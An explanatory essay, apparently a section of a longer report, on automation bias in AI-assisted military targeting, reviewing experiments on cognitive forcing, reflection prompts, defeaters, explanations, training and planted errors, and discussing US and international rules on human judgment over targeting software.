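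The tracking filter described earlier rejects 5% of good readings. If it gets one reading a second and warns the operator about every rejection, a healthy sensor will cause 180 false warnings an hour. An operator following 40 tracks would get 7,200 an hour.

Waiting for three rejections in a row would cut this to about 17 an hour across all 40 tracks, if the errors are independent. A real fault would then take at least three seconds to trigger a warning, a delay that is minor for most purposes but not when a missile may be a minute away. Seventeen an hour is still a lot, so a designer might have the system interrupt the operator only when a fault could change a pending decision, and log the rest. For example, a faulty camera matters much more if it supplied the only evidence for a strike than if it is pointing at an empty road.

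In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada propose software that monitors the operator and shows a cue to reconsider only when the operator's behaviour suggests too much or too little trust. An operator who was already checking carefully would see few interruptions. In their experiments, people who received such cues adjusted their trust better than people who received none.

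In targeting, though, the software would need a correct estimate of its own accuracy to detect that an officer was relying on it too much. If bad data had inflated that estimate, the software would not flag an officer who approved everything.

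## Designs, training and rules that make operators check

A display can't warn operators about a fault that also inflates the confidence figure it shows. Some researchers therefore want software to require more thought from operators before they can approve anything, even when the displayed confidence is high. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call this added effort epistemic friction. They distinguish weak automation bias, in which an operator follows the system without looking at easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the operator sees that evidence and follows the system anyway.

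In a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Some of the pilots who followed the automated advice may never have looked at the other indicators, while others may have looked and still believed the checklist.

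A hypothetical target file shows what each proposed remedy would do. Software labels a warehouse on the edge of a town as an ammunition depot, with 91% confidence, and recommends striking it. The file contains a satellite photograph of army lorries at the loading doors and a recent report of vehicles coming and going at night. The photograph is six years old. Three years ago the army left and a food wholesaler moved in.

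### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept a system's advice. In one version, the operator records a decision before the software shows its recommendation.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to make meals lower in carbohydrate. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received a suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so an army that tested such a design only on keen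 volunteers might overestimate its effect.

Most people know something about choosing ingredients. The West Point cadets and the participants in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues also answered before seeing the advice, but only the cadets, who could check a guide, mostly resisted wrong advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't measure the effect of answering first. They suggest that answering first does little to protect people from wrong advice when they have no evidence for their answer.

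In the warehouse case, the officer would look at the old photograph, see army lorries and write "depot", and the software would then give the same answer. The two conclusions would seem independent, though both relied on the same photograph, and the officer might end up more confident than before. The step would work better if the officer also had to state on the form when someone last saw the building in military use, and could answer "not enough evidence".

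### Questions about the officer's reasons

A reflection machine is a program that responds to a recommendation with questions for the operator. Haselager and colleagues described it for medical decision support, where the questions might be about why the system made a recommendation, what else could explain the data and what the system may have missed.

For the warehouse, a useful question would be "What is the latest evidence that the army still uses this building?" The officer would have to find the date of the photograph to answer it, and would then notice that the night traffic could belong to any business. Asking "Are you sure?" would probably achieve nothing. The design therefore depends on someone foreseeing that the age of the evidence matters, or on a language model that can read each file and work out what to ask.

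The reflection machine could have biases of its own. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is limited because the program asks questions instead of stating facts, which gives the operator less to defer to. But questions can still mislead, because they direct the operator's attention. An officer who answers five questions about civilians living near the warehouse may assume that somebody has already confirmed what the warehouse is.

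Mandatory questions can also become routine. After 200 files, an officer may paste the same sentence into every box. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to each answer. They add that over months the officer and a language model may adapt to each other until the questions no longer challenge the officer.

The evidence so far comes mostly from outside the military. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work on medicine and on face recognition for public safety, along with military research on which phase of a mission should include moral decisions. They report no trial in which a reflection machine stopped officers from approving wrong targets.

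### Facts that count against the recommendation

A defeater is a message that gives the operator a reason to doubt a particular recommendation. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, who proposed the framework in 2025, distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data behind the recommendation, while a rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion.

For the warehouse, an undercutting defeater might be "The only photograph showing military use is six years old." A rebutting defeater might be "A food wholesaler has listed this address for three years." Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters better suited to countering automation bias. The Minab case offers some support for this view, because the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed were only about the age of the data.

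However, software can show a rebutting defeater only if it has found contrary evidence. The warehouse file contains none, so the software would have to search business listings or request a new photograph. To show an undercutting defeater, it needs only the date of the old photograph. A targeting system should probably use the undercutting message to trigger the search, then show the officer whatever it finds.

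Too many messages would bring back the false-alarm problem, especially if most files contain old photographs and so carry the same warning. Jovchevski and colleagues leave the right number of defeaters to further research in each field.

They also recommend both tools only where there is time to reflect. If the questions and messages take three minutes per file, 1,000 planned targets need 50 hours of staff time, or five hours each for ten officers. That is a manageable amount of work for a list prepared before a war. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide would have to do this kind of thinking in training.

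### When explanations help

Many developers offer explanations, such as a highlighted part of an image or a list of factors behind a score, but these don't reliably make people more careful. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Vered and colleagues (2023), who found that in some cases explanations made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An older experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues suggests one reason. When 84 students read identical reasoning, they judged it more objective and rational if they thought it came from an expert system than from a person.

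In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations did reduce over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Finding the way through a large maze is hard, but checking a drawn route is fairly easy. When explanations saved little effort, participants tended to ignore them and accept the AI's answer. Offering more money for correct answers also made participants check more.

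In targeting, an explanation may make the wrong thing easy to check. The software could highlight the lorries, fence and loading doors in the warehouse photograph. The officer could confirm in seconds that they are there, and would then have more reason to approve. But the photograph is old and can't show whether the building is still a depot, which is the point in doubt. An explanation that put it beside a photograph from last week would make that easier to check.

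There may be no easy way to check a score like Lavender's. A list of the calls and movements behind a man's score explains the number, but an officer can't tell from it whether the man owned the phone at the time. Finding out may take as long as investigating him from scratch.

### Training on failures

Training can show operators how a system fails before they depend on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, although not always thoroughly enough. This was a small laboratory study, but it supports Hawley's advice to train Patriot crews on "tough cases".

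A course for targeting staff could include cases such as the warehouse, a phone that changed hands and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Trainees should have to find the fault themselves, because someone who has only heard that old records are dangerous may still not check a record's date. The cases would also need updating, since new software may fail in new ways.

Training seems to help less with what the system misses. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared individuals with two-person crews on simulated flight tasks, and found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following a wrong recommendation) but not omission errors (missing a problem the system didn't flag). This is probably because a wrong recommendation gives trained people something to question, but nothing prompts them to look when no alert appears.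 To reduce omission errors, a unit may have to give someone the separate job of searching areas where the software has reported nothing.

### Planting errors in the queue

Airports use a related method during real screening. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. A targeting unit could add files with known errors to its queue. Officers would get some of the feedback they rarely get in war, and their commander would learn how often bad recommendations get through.

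A few planted errors can't give a precise estimate of how often one officer approves bad files. If an officer approves two of 20 files with planted errors, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Testing fifty officers with 20 such files each would give the unit's rate to within about two percentage points, if the officers are similar. That would be precise enough to show whether officers approve more of the bad files when the daily quota rises.

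The planted files must resemble real mistakes, because an officer who rejects a hospital labelled as a tank factory may still approve a warehouse wrongly listed as a target. Planting false targets in a system that can order strikes is also dangerous, so the software would have to withdraw each one before anyone could assign a weapon to it. If officers suspect that an odd file is a test, they may treat a real one carelessly. It would be safer to run these tests on lists prepared for exercises, at the pace of real operations, although officers might then be more careful than usual.

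### Second reviewers and authority to pause

In the crew experiment by Skitka and colleagues, pairs made as many automation errors as individuals, so adding a reviewer may not be an effective safeguard. Both people see the same screen, and each may assume that the other is checking.

A second review is more useful if the reviewer hasn't seen the software's recommendation or the first officer's decision, and starts from different evidence. For the warehouse, the first officer could work from the intelligence file while the second received only the coordinates and a recent image. If the second officer wrote "food distribution", the disagreement would be obvious. This uses more staff time and imagery, so commanders might reserve it for targets in towns or cases where the evidence is old.

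A reviewer who finds a problem also needs the authority to stop the process. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that some organisations require extensive justification from anyone who departs from a system's recommendation. This makes it easier to agree, even if the operator can formally refuse. An army could reverse this by letting an analyst suspend a target with one click and a short reason, and requiring a commander to write a justification for restoring it.

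How well operators check also depends on what commanders hold them accountable for. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, participants made fewer commission and omission errors when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for a different part of the job, a tracking task, didn't help. A unit that judges officers by how many targets they approve is holding them accountable for the wrong thing. But Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that accountability can lead people to give more weight to irrelevant details as well as relevant ones.

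None of these measures helps officers whose orders leave them no time to check. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the reported errors with Lavender should not be called automation bias if its operators lacked reasonable time to check. They describe such cases as wrongful use of the system.

### Raising scepticism without losing good advice

An intervention that makes officers reject more bad recommendations may also make them reject more good ones. In an invented example, an officer reviews 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right and 100 wrong.

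| | Wrong ones stopped | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20 | 18 |
| General warning to distrust the software | 40 | 65 |
| A recent photograph in every file | 70 | 18 |

In signal detection terms, the warning raises the officer's threshold for approval but leaves sensitivity at about 1.2. The recent photograph raises sensitivity to about 2.6 because it gives the officer information that helps distinguish good files from bad ones.

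The general warning stops 20 more wrong attacks but also leads operators to miss 47 good targets, so it is still worthwhile if a wrong attack is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a missed target. Most commanders would presumably accept that tradeoff for planned strikes on buildings, but on a ship under missile attack, missing a target could get the crew killed.

Cognitive forcing, reflection machines and accountability could raise sensitivity if they lead the officer to find new evidence, but if they just make the officer uneasy, they only raise the threshold for approval. A trial that reports fewer approvals of wrong advice therefore also needs to report how often officers approved correct advice.

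Requiring approval from two people has a similar drawback. If two independent reviewers each reject 5% of good recommendations, together they reject almost 10%. An army can reduce that share by treating a first rejection as a request for more evidence instead of a final decision.

### The argument that approval is not enough

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a US House body, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

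The experiments support that argument. Someone who approves a strike on the warehouse after 20 seconds has satisfied a rule that a human must approve each strike, without finding out anything about the warehouse. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a June briefing for UN talks, Human Rights Watch asked states to keep the speed and scale of these systems within what their users can mentally handle. This is more useful than requiring another signature, because a military could measure how performance changes as the number of files per hour rises.

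Some people who are not critics of the Pentagon also distrust the approval step. Kahn (2025) writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security", but does not conclude that people should always have more control. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer does the job better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn argues that requiring human control can add to the mental load on people under stress, and that militaries should rely more on testing, training and doctrine.

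The catapult example is a good argument against requiring human intervention everywhere, but it doesn't transfer easily to target lists. The catapult's computer measures the aircraft's motion directly, and operators quickly see whether each launch worked. Nobody learns as quickly or reliably whether a warehouse on a target list was still a depot.

### What the rules require

Existing rules express the concern about human judgment in very different ways.

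| Rule | Requirement | What it covers | Can anyone test compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | US autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Partly: weapon performance can be measured, but "appropriate" has no set level |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Training that helps people understand AI's limits and reduces automation bias | Military AI in the states that endorse it | Training can be checked, but it has no required result |
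| UN draft text | Prohibitions and regulations, with a reference to automation bias | Lethal autonomous weapons | There is no binding duty to test yet |

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires weapon interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give them feedback on the system's status. An inspector could test this by disabling a component and seeing whether the crew notices. *Gettysburg*'s watch needed this kind of feedback when IFF failed. According to an official department summary, a weapon must also have shown suitable performance and reliability "under realistic conditions".

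The central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is much harder to test. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, objects in a letter to Congress that the Pentagon has not defined it and can rewrite the directive without a vote. Some flexibility is sensible, because a crew defending a ship from missiles has less time to decide than a team planning strikes a week ahead. But without a minimum amount of time or evidence, the Pentagon could call almost any review appropriate. Allies use similarly open language. The Cove, an Australian Army site, quotes a British policy that calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO principles that call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

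Coverage is an even bigger problem for targeting software, because the directive leaves out systems that only recommend targets. That boundary may be hard to draw for a program like Maven, which also lets users order the strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people already confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which can lead to dangerous oversights.

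### The 2026 revision and the bills in Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego noted in a letter to Hegseth that the order aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into harming civilians to get the host country to expel US forces. The revision was still pending in late July, according to Just Security.

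NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes slightly too far in reporting that the 2023 directive does not cover the use of AI or specific tests for it. The directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, but such principles don't give testers a limit on how many bad recommendations an operator may approve.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a Pentagon memo in January "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The directive itself seems to have remained in effect, since Trump ordered an update to it five months later and Gallego still described it as the Pentagon's core policy.

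Committees in both houses of Congress responded in June with drafts of the annual defence bill for 2027. The Senate version would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make the requirement harder to remove, but it would not make it easier to measure. The House version would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* explains. The House change matters more for a case like Minab because it would bring the software that helps build target lists under the directive.

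Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to require a human operator to decide whether to approve and engage each target, with enough time and information for genuine judgment. "Enough" is also vague, but an inspector can check measures such as minutes per file and the age of the newest evidence.

### International commitments

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a US-led statement that more than 50 countries have endorsed. Under its training provision, these countries should ensure that people who use military AI, and commanders who approve its use, understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make sound judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems that the US directive leaves out.

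But the declaration is not legally binding and sets no standard for the training, so a country could comply with an hour of slides. The experiments suggest that training would be better if trainees worked through failures, but that even this might not reduce omission errors.

Government experts at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have been working on a shared draft, the "rolling text", which Kahn notes refers to automation bias. On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch praised its structure of prohibitions and regulations and its emphasis on the role of humans (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). In January, the organisation had reminded states that the text was a basis for negotiations, not "an end in itself", and that they still had to agree a binding treaty (*Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal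 Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2026).

Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to software that recommends that a human officer target a warehouse. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for governments: add decision-support systems to the existing talks, start a separate process for them, or make no special arrangement. They recommend that states consider a separate process, but recognise the trade-offs. Adding decision-support systems to the existing talks would use years of work on human control, but could slow negotiations that have yet to produce a treaty.

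Whichever forum governments choose, they could write a rule that an inspector can test. The US directive already requires weapons to perform suitably under realistic conditions, and a similar rule could cover targeting software and its operators together. Testers would plant known errors, including old photographs, in the target queue and run it at wartime speed. They would measure how many bad targets the operators approved and how many good ones they rejected. A military would probably classify the results, but it could show them to a legislative committee or an independent inspector.

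Such a test would not restrain commanders who bypass a warning, as some reportedly did before the strike on Minab. To restrain them, the rule would also have to require the software to record who overrode each warning and why, in a log that the people responsible cannot delete.
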